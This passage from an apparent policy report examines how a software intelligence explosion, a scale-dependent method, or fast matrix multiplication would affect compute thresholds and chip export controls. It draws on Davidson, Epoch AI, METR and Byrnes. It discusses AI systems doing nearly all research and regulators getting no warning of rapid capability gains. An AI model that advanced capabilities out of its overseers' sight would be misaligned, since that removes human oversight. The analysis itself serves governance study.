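Davidson thought ρ most likely lay between −0.2 and 0. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. If progress is normally threefold a year, such a rise would take ten and a half years, so fitting it into one year would require an average pace more than ten times today's. Epoch AI's value of −0.4 for ρ would rule that out. If progress is normally tenfold a year, the rise would take five years, and the required speed-up would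 be just below the maximum that Epoch AI's value allows. The dispute therefore also depends on the normal rate of progress, which researchers don't agree on.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled suggests that AI labour already helps a lot. The finding can't settle the dispute about ρ, because Anthropic was also buying more chips at the time.

### Consequences for thresholds and controls

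If Byrnes is right, compute policy would become much less effective. A superintelligence trained with 6 × 10^20 operations would use about 1/17,000 of the European threshold and less than a thousandth of the cap in MIRI's draft agreement. He expects tens of thousands of people and organisations could train one, and that knowing what runs in every large data centre would help only slightly. Chips would still affect how many copies each side could run.

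A ban on research would address this danger more directly, but Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace these models, because those researchers can present their work as safer.

A scale-dependent method found late would preserve or widen the lead of the companies with the most chips, which would maintain or strengthen the effect of export controls. Compute thresholds would be less effective, because a company could keep each training run below 10^26 operations and still produce a model far more capable than legislators anticipated. A cap on compute would reduce the gain from the method while it lasted, but lifting the cap quickly could let companies use more compute and gain more from the method at the same time.

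A practical version of fast matrix multiplication would cause a problem for laws that count operations, because the count for a large model might fall a thousandfold while the model stayed the same. Regulators could avoid this by calculating compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. A country under export controls would get much more from the chips it had, but so would its rivals.

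A software intelligence explosion would make a fixed threshold obsolete within months. After a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a capability that used to take 10^26 operations to train would take 10^21, about as many as GPT-2 took. Regulators relying on the threshold might get no warning, since a company could make this progress without any training run larger than its earlier ones. They would have to monitor how much compute the company uses for research and how much of that research is done by AI.

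Chip controls would still matter a lot, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips would have about a tenth of the research compute and, once AI did nearly all the work, a tenth of the labour. In the formula above, cutting both inputs to a tenth cuts the pace of progress to a tenth, whatever ρ is. The country would probably fall behind unless it could steal or copy what its rival found.
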